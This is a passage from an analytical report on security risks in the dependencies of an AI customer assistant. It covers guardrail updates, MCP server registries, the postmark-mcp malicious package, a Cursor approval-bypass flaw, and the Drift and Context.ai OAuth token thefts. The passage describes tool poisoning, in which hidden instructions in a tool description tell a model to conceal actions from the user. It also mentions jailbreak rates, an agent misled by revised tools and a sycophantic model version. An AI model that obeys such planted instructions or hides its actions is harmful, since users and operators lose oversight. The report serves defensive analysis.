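The effect on wrongly blocked requests is less clear. Ming and colleagues give separate figures for only two of the threats. In the gambling test, the share of harmless requests blocked fell from 17.79% with the original guardrail to 1.50% with the version trained on that threat. In the role-play test, it fell from 66.87% to 1.71%. The original had already caught 97% of the harmful requests in the role-play test, so nearly all the improvement there came from blocking fewer harmless ones. For the other four threats, the paper gives only F1, which combines missed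 harmful requests and wrongly blocked harmless ones in a single score. It also gives no rate of wrong blocks for customers' traffic as a whole.

The release rule would allow a substantial increase in wrong blocks. Sangfor can deploy a version if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier threat. In a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, a guardrail that catches 98 harmful requests and wrongly blocks two harmless ones scores 98. If the next version also catches 98 but wrongly blocks 12, it scores 93.3, which is within the limit. Each version is compared only with the one before, so small losses could also add up over several revisions, although in practice they did not. A customer who cares about wrong blocks should ask for that figure separately.

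### Why freezing can be the less safe choice

The Sangfor results are a good argument against freezing a guardrail. On the gambling test, the original version caught 43% of the harmful requests, while the version trained on that threat caught 99%. A customer who insisted on keeping the version approved in March would have stayed exposed to threats already present in live traffic. The gap overstates what an average frozen guardrail would miss, because Sangfor chose these threats after the guardrail had failed on them. But attackers also look for what a guardrail misses, so those failures matter more than an average would suggest.

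Freezing a model also preserves its faults. If OpenAI had offered the 25 April version as a permanent snapshot, a customer who pinned it would have kept the sycophancy after it was gone for everyone else.

Newer versions of a model are not reliably better at resisting misuse. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), found confirmed failure rates of 5.76%, 2.72% and 8.19% for three successive Claude versions. However, the last round of testing used a different attacking model.

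A version's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it is more or less secure. For known threats, there is usually a stronger case for updating a guardrail built to block them than for updating a general model, whose provider may be trying to improve many other things at once.

### Notice, overlap and retesting

With advance notice, the retailer knows when to run its tests. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models and to list known limitations. That would help with planned updates, but xAI could not have announced the stray instructions of July 2025 in advance, and Anthropic could not have announced its August bugs. For unplanned changes, customers need monitoring or a quick incident report.

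Notice must also leave enough time to act. xAI said it would remove eight models from its API on 15 May 2026. Willison (2026) quotes a customer who had just spent time and money moving to one of them, Grok 4.1 Fast. The customer complained of having less than two weeks' notice and no comparably fast, cheap replacement.

During an overlap period, the old and new versions are both available. The retailer can send the same customer messages to both, show customers only the old version's answers, and check where the filters respond differently. It can also change its model and its filter one at a time, which makes a fault easier to trace. If the new version causes trouble after the switch, the retailer can return to the old one. OpenAI and Anthropic recovered from their bad updates similarly, by restoring earlier versions they had kept. But an overlap also keeps a version with a known weakness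 in use longer, so an urgent security fix justifies a shorter overlap than a change of style does.

In a gradual rollout, unlike an overlap, the provider moves a growing share of traffic to the new version. Anthropic promised gradual rollouts for any change to Claude Code that might reduce intelligence. This approach limits the damage from a bad update, but during the rollout, requests to the same model name can reach either version. A customer needs separate names to compare the two properly.

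The retailer has to retest the safeguards together with the model. It should send harmful requests to see what gets through, harmless ones to see what the filters wrongly block, and a few that the model should refuse, to check that the refusal still triggers the right rule. The team should run the same tests on each version and add new ones after each incident, as OpenAI did for sycophancy.

The number of tests matters as much as their content. If none of 100 harmful requests succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3%. To distinguish a rate of 3% from one of 6%, the team would need roughly 750 attempts on each version, given the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). A team that can run only a hundred would easily notice that its refund filter had stopped triggering, but could well miss a doubling of the rate at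 which the model complies with harmful requests.

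## Silent changes in the public registry of MCP servers

Other people change the assistant's tools on their own schedules, and retesting the model and its filters does not cover those tools. The retailer uses two MCP servers, and thousands more are available through a public registry whose earliest records date from September 2025.

### From a registry name to a tool call

Suppose the retailer's developers look for a parcel-tracking server in the registry. Its entry has a name, a short description, and either a pointer to a package to install or the address of a server that somebody else runs. The developers copy the install command or the address into the configuration of their host, the application that contains the model. A component of the host called a client handles the connection to the server. Some hosts, such as the code editor Cursor, ask at this point whether the user trusts the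 server.

Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, the client then requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that defines the inputs it accepts. The model reads this list and picks a tool. The client sends the call, the server runs its code, and the result goes back to the model.

A person may get another chance to object before the call. The 2025 Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that applications ask for confirmation and that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. An assistant that answers customers at night can't wait for an employee to approve each call. An application could ask only about risky calls, but most servers don't label them. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had none of the optional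 labels that indicate, for example, whether a tool only reads data or can also delete it.

Almost everything in this sequence can change after the user has approved it:

| What the user relied on | How it can change later | What the client can notice |
|---|---|---|
| The registry name | The publisher points it to another package or host | Nothing, unless it looks up the entry again and compares |
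| The installed package | The host fetches a newer version | A new version number |
| The stored command or address | Somebody edits the configuration file | The edit, if it kept a copy or hash of the old text |
| The tool descriptions | The server returns a different list | The new text, if it kept the old one |
| The code behind a remote tool | The operator changes it | Nothing |

The protocol lets a server send a message when its tool list changes, after which the client should request the list again. The message doesn't trigger a request for the user's approval, and some clients ignore it. In *MCP*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, developers complain that the editor doesn't act on the message during a session. A client that ignores it keeps giving the model the old tool descriptions, even if the server's code now does something else.

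A July 2026 revision removed the opening exchange between client and server and the sessions that followed it. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes, tool lists also no longer vary between connections. This should make it easier for two customers to check that they see the same tools, though a dishonest server could break the rule and any server can still change its list from day to day. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38* that the protocol does not require proof of a server's identity or of the integrity of its content. A client identifies a server only by its address or its location on the user's machine.

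### A census of 21,643 servers

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Obada Kraishan of Texas Tech University downloaded the whole registry in August 2026. Publishers add a record each time they release a new version, so the registry held 72,606 version records for 21,643 servers. To find changes, Kraishan compared consecutive records for the 8,900 servers that had more than one.

The comparison covered the description, the packages and the remote addresses. Kraishan called a change silent if the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed.

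| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to description, packages or addresses | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | 3,612 | 40.6% |
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

These changes are less silent than changes to a hosted model, because each came with a new version record. Someone who watched the version numbers would know that the publisher had released something, but not what it was.

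The registry can't show changes to the tools themselves. Its format has no field for tool definitions, and none of the 72,606 records contains any. If the courier rewrote the description of its tracking tool tomorrow, or added a tool that issues refunds, its registry entry could stay the same. The census therefore measures how often publishers change a server's public listing, but not how often they change the tool definitions that the model reads.

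### Rewritten descriptions and moved hosts

About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had a rewritten description. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, notes that the registry limits this text to 100 characters, so many of the rewrites could be spelling corrections or better slogans.

The silent share may also be slightly too high. The servers that rewrote a description and those that moved hosts add up to exactly 3,612, the total for silent changes. This could be a coincidence, because the census also counted some package changes as silent. But if it simply added the two groups, it double-counted any servers that did both, and the true share is between 36.4% and 40.6%.

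The host moves matter more for security because the new machine receives whatever the user sends to the tool. Kraishan does not claim that any of the 370 was malicious and thinks most were routine migrations. A company changing its cloud provider would look the same in the data as an attacker redirecting the company's traffic.

Two details make the moves less alarming. The registry ties each name to a GitHub account or a verified web domain, so a stranger can't take over a name without taking over the account or domain. And clients look up the name when they install a server, so a client that saved the address would presumably keep contacting the old host. A move would then affect only new users and clients that look up the name again. Neither detail would help if the legitimate owner sold the project, or if an attacker stole the owner's credentials, as happened to LiteLLM.

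Bharti examined another way a name could pass to a new owner, which is for its entry to disappear from the registry and later return. Over 88.6 days in 2026, this kind of disappearance and return happened 778 times. The entry had changed in only 43 of those cases, and most of the disappearances were probably technical glitches.

### Most entries stay the same

Kraishan's percentages leave out servers that have published only one version. Of all servers in the registry, 21% had changed their listing and about 17% had done so silently. Bharti's figures are similar. Of the 18,748 servers he observed several times, 75.2% never changed their entry, and the busiest 5% accounted for 61% of all changes.

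Because the same servers kept changing, the daily rate of change is a misleading guide to how many servers change in a month. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If every server were equally likely to change each day, 1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰, or about 36%, would have changed at least once within 30 days. The actual figure was 11.9%. In the registry, 15,805 changes came from only 4,652 servers. The estimates above for hosted models make the same assumption, but their error is probably smaller, since most of the endpoints that changed did so only once.

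Kraishan reports that among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, and concludes that a typical user's review was out of date the same day. That would be true only for a user who installed the server within hours of its release. New publishers often fix mistakes on the first day. In one group that Bharti followed from the start, the rate of changes fell from about 20 per 1,000 server-days in the first week to about 7 in the tenth week.

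Many entries in both studies may not matter to anyone. Afsar randomly selected 400 servers that run on the user's machine and install from npm, the main JavaScript package registry, and tried to start each one once. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange. Another 13.3% needed credentials that he didn't supply, and 37.5% failed to start. Some of those might have worked on a second attempt, but the MCP registry clearly has more entries than working tools.

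Rechecking only the servers that change most would miss most changed descriptions. Bharti ranked servers by their past changes and rechecked the top 5%. This caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions later changed, because few of those servers' descriptions had changed before. About half of the changed descriptions belonged to servers added after the ranking. Rechecking every description that changes is more thorough and not much work for a program, since only about 39 changed per day.

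### The threefold odds of a serious weakness

Kraishan also searched the source code of 14,353 servers for 31 patterns that suggest a security weakness. Among the servers with several versions, those with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. This ratio compares odds, not probabilities, so if 10% of the other servers had such a finding, about 25% of those with silent changes would, rather than 30%.

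The comparison doesn't adjust for project size, which could explain part of the difference. A large project has more code in which a pattern can match, and it may well publish more versions, each of which could introduce a change. In a separate analysis, Kraishan found that code size was strongly related to high-severity findings. He attributes both the changes and the weaknesses to careless maintenance. A user could therefore treat frequent unexplained changes as a reason to look more closely at a server, but freezing its description would not make its code safer.

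Many of the findings were also wrong. One person checked 294 of them by hand and judged 165, or 56%, to be real. Accuracy ranged from 93% for packages without fixed versions to 17% for command injection, in which an attacker gets a server to run the attacker's commands. After correcting for these errors, Kraishan lowered the estimated share of servers with a high-severity weakness from 11.1% to roughly 7.6%. Most of these servers left a network connection open without a password or similar protection.

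There was only one reviewer, so it is unknown how often a second would have disagreed. The reviewer followed written rules and counted doubtful cases as false alarms, which lowers the corrected figure. Neither issue affects the 51.1% and 40.6% figures, which come from comparing registry records and require no judgment about what counts as a weakness.

Popularity is little help in choosing a server, because a project's number of GitHub stars had almost no correlation with its number of findings.

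### No overt tool poisoning, with large gaps

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions to the model in a tool's description, such as an order to conceal an action from the user. It is probably the most discussed attack on MCP, but the scan found no case of it in 14,353 servers. Taken at face value, this result means that at most about 0.03% of such servers, or four in a set this size, contain obvious tool poisoning.

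The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The scanner searched for poisoning in tool descriptions taken from source code, but it recovered descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. It apparently had nothing to search for the other two-thirds. If we include only those 4,238 repositories, the upper limit is about 0.09%. The hand-checked sample contained no poisoned tools, so it doesn't show whether the scanner would have recognised one.

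The scanner used four text patterns, which an attacker could avoid by rephrasing or disguising the instructions. It also could not examine the third of the registry that had no source code available. For servers that run remotely, the published code may differ from what the operator is running. Shen and colleagues cite community reports of poisoned descriptions in two other registries, Smithery and Glama, so the attack probably occurs outside the laboratory. The census is still decent evidence that crude poisoning was rare in the official registry in August 2026.

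### Changes to the tools themselves

To study what the registry leaves out, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 past versions of 515 servers for *MCPEvol-Bench* and compared the tools in the earliest versions with those in the latest. Publishers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%, so fewer than half remained unchanged.

This is consistent with Bharti's finding that three-quarters of registry entries never changed. Liu and colleagues chose servers with a published history, averaging 18 versions each, and followed them throughout that history. Together, the two results suggest that a stable registry entry is poor evidence of stable tools.

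They also tested 1,869 remote servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%, a drop of 20.7 percentage points. The paper describes this as 20.7% of the servers becoming unavailable, but the number of working servers fell by more than a quarter. The authors attribute the drop to compatibility problems caused by updates. The error messages they report, mainly "bad request" and "internal server error", could have other causes, such as a developer no longer maintaining the server.

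A seemingly harmless edit to a tool's description can change what an AI agent does. In one experiment, a language model acted as a developer and revised a tool that looks up train tickets. The tool accepted either a city's name or a station code, and the new description mentioned that another tool could supply the codes. An agent that had asked for all trains between Beijing and Shanghai now looked up codes first and searched only one pair of stations, so it missed some trains.

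Five rounds of such revisions lowered GPT-5.4's average score on 201 tasks from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10. It is less clear that real updates lower scores. Liu and colleagues also found that agents scored lower on old versions of real servers than on current ones, which they take as confirmation, but this means the agents did better after the updates. The tasks had been written for the current versions, so the result mainly shows that agents do worse when the tools don't match the task.

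Some updates expand what a tool can do without breaking existing calls. *SchemaCaps* (2026) compared 228 pairs of releases and found 20 in which every old call still worked but a tool had gained a potentially sensitive input. One server for automating mobile phones added two inputs for local file paths to 37 of its tools. A test that repeats old calls would still pass, but a manipulated model could now use those tools on files they couldn't access before. The 20 pairs came from only six servers, and the study identified sensitive inputs partly by their names, so its results don't show how common the problem is across the registry.

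### postmark-mcp

None of these studies identified an attack, but in September 2025 a developer used an MCP server to attack its users. Postmark, an email-sending service, had an official MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm, so the name "postmark-mcp" was available there. Somebody else copied the official code and published it under that name.

According to Koi, the security firm that discovered the attack, fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 then added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the package developer's server. Postmark confirmed this account and said it had nothing to do with the package. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, gives the same version number, citing Google's open-source security team.

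ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) gives 15 September as the date of the first upload, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version to 17 September. If both are right, the developer went through all fifteen clean versions in about two days, whereas Koi wrote of tools that are legitimate for months before they turn malicious. A high version number can make a package look established, but a developer can reach one very quickly.

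Nobody knows how many emails the developer received. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 a day by assuming that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each by a different organisation that sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, calls this a guess. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but existing installations kept secretly sending the developer copies of emails.

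Requiring approval would not have helped much. Koi says that nothing else changed in version 1.0.16, so a team that compared the tool descriptions would have found no difference. A host that asked for confirmation before each email would have shown only the recipient the model chose, because the server added the other address afterwards. The assistant would then have correctly reported that it had sent the message.

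Pinning the package to an earlier version would have protected users, as it did with LiteLLM. Waiting a few days before updating might not have, because the OSV entry dates from 26 September, nine days after the malicious release. Comparing the package with Postmark's code on GitHub would have revealed the added line, but only to someone who had noticed that the package and the official code came from different people.

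### An approval tied to a name

The code editor Cursor had a flaw in how it tracked users' approval of MCP servers. A Cursor project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers, and developers often share this file with the rest of the project. Each entry has a name and a command that starts the server on the developer's machine. When Cursor found a new entry, it prompted the user to approve it.

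Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied a user's approval of an MCP entry to the entry's name. If somebody, such as a colleague or an intruder using a colleague's account, later replaced the harmless command the user had approved under that name, Cursor ran the new one without asking every time the user opened the project.

The researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it on 29 July in version 1.3. The official record, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), gives the flaw a severity of 7.2 out of 10. An attacker needed permission to change the shared project or some other way to write files on the victim's machine. The researchers demonstrated the attack, but unlike postmark-mcp, it has no known victims. The US cybersecurity agency CISA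 recorded no known exploitation when it added its assessment in early August.

Since the fix, any edit to an entry, even an added space, triggers a new approval request. But people who see many harmless requests may stop reading them. Shen and colleagues list this "consent fatigue" among the threats to MCP systems.

The new check also covers only the text of the configuration, where a command can start a package without specifying a version. A Cursor user who had approved postmark-mcp in that form would presumably have seen no new approval request when the package turned malicious, because the configuration had not changed.

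## The Drift chatbot breach of August 2025 and delegated access

The retailer's code contains no record of its account connection, unlike an MCP server that a developer has approved, which has an entry in a configuration file. The integration service can use its token to access the customer records even when no one is talking to the assistant. In August 2025, attackers used tokens of this kind, stolen from the maker of the AI chatbot Drift, to copy data from the accounts of the company's customers.

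### How an outside app gets into an account

Most such connections use OAuth, a standard for giving an app access to an account without giving it the password. The retailer's administrator clicks "connect", logs in to the customer-record system with a password and a second factor, reviews the permissions requested by the integration service, and approves them. The record system then issues the service two secret strings, an access token and a refresh token. The service sends the access token with each request. The access token usually expires soon, and the service then uses the refresh token to get a new one, so the administrator may not have to log in again for months.

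The record system normally accepts a token from anyone who presents it. It checks the password and second factor only when the administrator approves the connection. A thief with the tokens therefore bypasses multi-factor authentication, as Konthalapally notes in *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue*.

This arrangement, called delegated access, makes the integration service a dependency, because the customer records are now only as safe as the service's copy of the tokens. The dependency does not appear in any package list, because the permission is a setting in the record system and the tokens are stored on the service's machines. The retailer's lockfile does not change when the administrator clicks "approve".

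### From a GitHub account to customers' tokens

Companies put Drift on their websites as a chat icon in the corner of the page. Salesloft, a sales-software company in Atlanta, owned Drift. Many of these companies connected it to Salesforce, the online service where they kept customer records and support tickets.

The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's page of security notices. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. Mandiant, the security firm Salesloft hired to investigate, dates the start of the intrusion to 22 March. Its published summary mentions stolen GitHub access tokens and secrets copied from environment variables, much like those the LiteLLM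 attackers took from a release pipeline. The summary doesn't explain how the attackers first got the GitHub tokens.

The thefts from customers came about four and a half months later. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group, dates them from as early as 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers exported large amounts of data, including records of accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for the data service Snowflake. The report concludes that they mainly wanted credentials for further break-ins. They found some, and a Google spokesperson confirmed in AJC's *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025) that the data contained victims' secrets.

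### Three minutes at Cloudflare

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually detailed account of what the attackers did in its Salesforce system. They first logged in with Drift's credential at 22:14 UTC on 12 August and listed the kinds of records they could access. Over the next two days they ran a broad query on support cases, worked out how Cloudflare's support team handled them, and looked up Salesforce's request limits. They returned after nearly 48 hours, on 16 August, to count the cases.

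On 17 August they switched to a different server and started a bulk export, which copied the text of the support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. They deleted the export job 24 seconds later, but enough logs remained for Cloudflare to reconstruct it.

The stolen text included contact details and whatever customers had written to the support team. Cloudflare doesn't ask for passwords or keys in support tickets, but people paste them in when something is broken. Its staff searched the text, found 104 Cloudflare API tokens and replaced them all. They saw no sign that anyone had misused the tokens.

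The owners of those tokens had a transitive dependency on Drift, because they used Cloudflare and Cloudflare used Drift. They had no obvious way to know that a chatbot on Cloudflare's website was connected to the system that held their support messages. Cloudflare notified them on 2 September, sixteen days after the export.

### How the known scope widened

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft posted a notice asking administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce and said that customers who had not connected the two were unaffected. Cloudflare did not learn that it was a victim until 23 August. In its next detailed update, which Salesforce Ben dates to 26 August, Salesloft repeated that only customers with the Salesforce connection were affected.

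Salesloft's notice understated the breach. On 28 August Google reported that the attackers had also used tokens from the Drift Email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. It told customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. Elastic, a search-software company, found that its Salesforce system was untouched but that the email connection had exposed one mailbox. In the eight days between Salesloft's notice and Google's report, a customer in Elastic's position who believed the notice had no reason to check for a breach.

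Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September. Mandiant gives 5 September as the end of the intrusion, so the attackers may have kept some access to Salesloft's systems for two weeks after the tokens stopped working. The summary doesn't say what, if anything, they did in that time.

The usual figure of 700 victims is better evidence of how many organisations the attackers could try to breach than of how many lost data. It comes from Austin Larsen of Google, who told Cybersecurity Dive in August that his group was aware of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Later accounts often drop the "potentially". *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue* says attackers compromised the Salesforce systems of more than 700 organisations. But CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* includes the identity-software company Okta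 among the 700, and the attackers failed to get into Okta's system. Neither Google's report nor Salesloft's notices give a count of confirmed thefts. By the time of CyberScoop's article in September, nearly 40 companies had said publicly that the attacks had involved them.

### What customers could and could not see

A customer could have looked up which apps had access to its Salesforce system and what Drift's permissions allowed. It could also have noticed the attackers' requests. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that Drift's traffic came from a fixed set of internet addresses that Salesloft had published before the attack. The attackers used other addresses, some of which were exit points of the anonymity network Tor. One of their programs used the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher" in its requests to Salesforce.

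These signs were easier to recognise afterwards. Sales tools normally read sales records, and Cloudflare warns that logs of traffic between two outside services can be hard to collect. Larsen and colleagues advised victims to open a support case with Salesforce to get the exact queries. The security company Zscaler learned of the misuse from Salesforce a week after the thefts had ended.

Customers could not see where Salesloft kept their tokens or that a stranger had joined its GitHub account as a guest. Vendor questionnaires are meant to give customers this kind of information, and Salesloft had passed Zscaler's. Sam Curry, Zscaler's chief information security officer, told CyberScoop that he still did not know how the attackers had got the tokens out.

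### Whether it mattered that Drift was an AI product

The attackers did not need to trick the chatbot, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they used its language model. The same theft would have worked on a calendar app. From late October 2025, attackers used the same method to steal and reuse tokens from Gainsight, which makes customer relationship management software. According to Okta, they could reach the tokens of more than 200 organisations there.

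The access customers had given Drift mattered much more. Cloudflare used the chatbot to let website visitors get in touch, which needs little more than permission to create a record. Drift's credential also allowed bulk export of support cases. Cloudflare doesn't say whether Drift required this permission or an administrator had granted more than necessary.

AI products may make the problem worse because their makers promote how much the products can do in other accounts. An agent that prepares a presentation from a user's email, calendar and files needs to read all three, and users find it simpler to approve everything once than to consider each permission.

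### Vercel and Context.ai, 2026

This happened at Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications. In June 2025 the start-up Context.ai released an office suite whose AI agents could act in a user's other accounts. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one of its employees signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026).

In March 2026, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired investigators, notified one customer and shut the product down. It did not announce until 19 April, after hearing from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens and had apparently used one to get into Vercel's Google Workspace.

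Vercel (2026) confirms that the attack started with Context.ai. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to reach the employee's Vercel account, and then moved into Vercel's internal systems. These systems stored customers' application environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys. The attacker decrypted variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel initially described those affected as a limited subset of its customers and later found a small number of additional accounts. It closed the incident on 16 October.

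In their statements, neither company explains how a token for an office app allowed someone to take over a whole Google account. Context.ai points to Vercel's settings, which seem to have let an employee grant broad access to a company account. Vercel describes the attacker as highly sophisticated. Both descriptions could be true, though each favors the company that gave it.

Attackers again got in with a stolen token rather than by manipulating a model. But Cloudflare as a company had chosen Drift, whereas Vercel was connected to Context.ai by one person's sign-up. No customer contract required Context.ai to notify Vercel, and a review of Vercel's suppliers would have missed the app unless it also covered what employees had connected.

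### Which remedies block which step

| Remedy | Step it acts on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of connected apps | Finding forgotten or unapproved connections before a theft | Nobody removes the app, or its maker shares the access with others |
| Narrow permissions | Reading data with a stolen token | The app really does need the sensitive data |
| Short-lived tokens | Using a token long after the theft | The attacker works quickly or steals the replacement |
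| Address restrictions | Using a token from the attacker's own machine | The attacker sends requests from the vendor's servers |
| Quick revocation | Continuing to use a token after discovery | The attacker has already copied the data |

Address restrictions have the best evidence behind them. Okta had configured Salesforce to accept requests only from approved addresses, and *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that attempts to use Okta's stolen Drift token failed for that reason. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, said that setting up such restrictions can take days or weeks of testing, and many online services don't offer them. The attackers had also been inside Drift's cloud environment, and if they had managed to send their queries from there, those might have come from approved addresses.

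Okta also recommends tying each token to the software that requested it. With a method called DPoP, the app holds a private key and uses it to sign every request, so the token is useless without the key. This would have stopped a thief who had only the tokens, but not one who also found the key stored next to them. Okta, which sells products that support DPoP, doesn't discuss that case.

An access token that expires in an hour gives little protection if the thief also has the refresh token, and *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue* reports that these attackers had both. After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing its integration secrets every week. The attackers had made their main export from Cloudflare about 109 hours after their first login, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have had about a 65% chance (109/168) of falling within that period. An attacker who knew the schedule could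 have exported the cases on the first evening, since the export took only three minutes.

Narrow permissions limit the loss even if every other control fails. The Drift Email tokens gave access only to mailboxes that customers had connected to Drift, so the attackers could not read the rest of a company's mail. The security company Sophos used Drift but had not connected it directly to Salesforce. According to Sophos' *Salesloft Drift security incident* (2025), this significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data.

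An inventory helps only if somebody acts on it. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July but left the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still relied on it, and the attackers used it during that time. Secureworks, which Sophos owns, had removed Drift and all its connections in April, before the thefts from customers began. An inventory also lists only direct suppliers, which may rely on other companies. Context.ai's agents reached other accounts through another company's service, and between February and May 2026 Salesloft announced three new subcontractors for services including Drift.

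The revocation of Drift's OAuth tokens on 20 August came at least two days too late to protect most of the data. Salesloft could cancel these tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to cancel each key themselves. Revoking the tokens also didn't protect passwords that the attackers had already found in support tickets, which victims had to track down and change one by one.

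Customers can revoke a token earlier if they notice the misuse themselves. The retailer could ask the integration service which IP addresses it uses and block requests from any others. If the record system doesn't allow blocking, the retailer could set an alert for those requests instead. At Cloudflare, such an alert on 12 August would have left four and a half days to cancel Drift's access before the main export.

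## Bills of materials for AI systems

A bill of materials is supposed to list every dependency, like the ingredients on a packet of food, while an inventory of connected apps covers only one kind. The version for ordinary software is a software bill of materials (SBOM).

In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner agencies revised their advice on what a software bill of materials should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) recommends listing each component's name, version, producer, licence and hash, at least one standard identifier, and the components it depends on. The list should also carry its author's signature and state when the author made it, with which tool, and at what stage of development.

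### Looking up a newly announced flaw

Suppose the retailer's gateway library is LiteLLM 1.82.6. Its SBOM entry would identify it as pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.6, which gives the registry, package name and version. In April, LiteLLM disclosed that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 allowed SQL injection. A scanner can compare the listed version with that range and report a match. A company with hundreds of applications can check all their SBOMs at once instead of searching its servers for the package.

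CISA also wants recipients to be able to conclude that a flaw doesn't affect them if the affected component isn't listed, so it asks authors to include transitive dependencies. Many of the people exposed to the March attack got LiteLLM through another package, so a list of only the packages they had chosen would have omitted it.

Even a complete SBOM could have missed the March malware, which was available for three hours at most. An SBOM made at the retailer's last release would list version 1.82.6, even if a test server had installed 1.82.8 that afternoon. The retailer would have needed installation logs to find that server.

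### Flaws that scanners miss or hide

A match between a component in a bill of materials and a known vulnerability doesn't prove that the product is vulnerable, because the product may never run the faulty code. Suppliers can publish a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, a machine-readable note that a particular flaw does not affect a particular product. Scanners use these statements to reduce false alarms.

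Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis*, tested whether scanners apply VEX statements correctly. They built four small Java applications that used a library called lib1, which relied on a version of the logging package Log4j with a known flaw. A VEX statement declared that lib1 was not affected. One application used Log4j only through lib1, so it was safe. The other three also used Log4j's vulnerable code themselves, without declaring it as a dependency. A scanner working correctly would have dropped its warning for the first application and kept it for the other three.

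None of the three scanners did so. Grype and CVE-Bin-Tool kept all four warnings, because the statement named lib1 and they were scanning the applications. Trivy, which attackers had used in March to get at LiteLLM's credentials, applied the statement to Log4j itself and dropped all four. Trivy's error is more serious, because it hides a real flaw from a team that has an SBOM and an accurate statement from its supplier.

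Developers sometimes copy a library and rename it, so a scanner that looks for the original name finds nothing. The two common SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can record where a copy came from. In a second test, Rasheed and colleagues gave four scanners lists that contained a renamed copy of part of Log4j. No scanner found the flaw when the list didn't record the copy's origin. Once the origin was added, three scanners found the flaw in the SPDX list, but none found it in the CycloneDX list. The three may have just matched the original package's name, which the SPDX list now contained, and the researchers caution that the result doesn't prove the scanners interpreted the relationship between the copy and the original.

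These were constructed cases, so they don't show how often real SBOMs mislead scanners. But copying is common, and an earlier study that the paper cites found 419 vulnerable variants of one release of a Java library. Models probably have the same problem, since people often fine-tune or compress a model and upload the result under a new name.

The researchers also wrote a program that reads compiled code and adds missing links to an SBOM. It found one of the three undeclared uses of Log4j and added no false link for the safe application. The other two uses were indirect calls of kinds the program was not designed to detect.

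### What an AI-BOM adds

An AI-BOM extends a software bill of materials (SBOM) to cover models and data. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the member countries' cybersecurity agencies, published minimum elements for AI-BOMs in collaboration with the European Commission. These elements supplement an ordinary SBOM and fall into seven groups: the AI-BOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance.

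A model's entry lists its version, producer, architecture and training methods, a hash of its weights, its known limitations and any model it was derived from. A dataset's entry covers its origin, collection, processing and licence, and whether it contains sensitive material. When researchers found child abuse images in the LAION-5B dataset, nobody could look up which models had been trained on it, and entries like these would have helped.

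The system's entry includes its data flows and the outside services it calls. If the courier in the retailer example published an accurate list, the retailer could learn that a second language model was reading its customers' messages.

The G7 list has no separate element for prompts, although a changed system prompt caused two of the Grok incidents. Some other AI-BOM proposals include prompts and model settings. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered recording how much a system can decide by itself, but left this out because countries may handle it differently.

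SPDX and CycloneDX can both describe AI components, but they organise the information differently:

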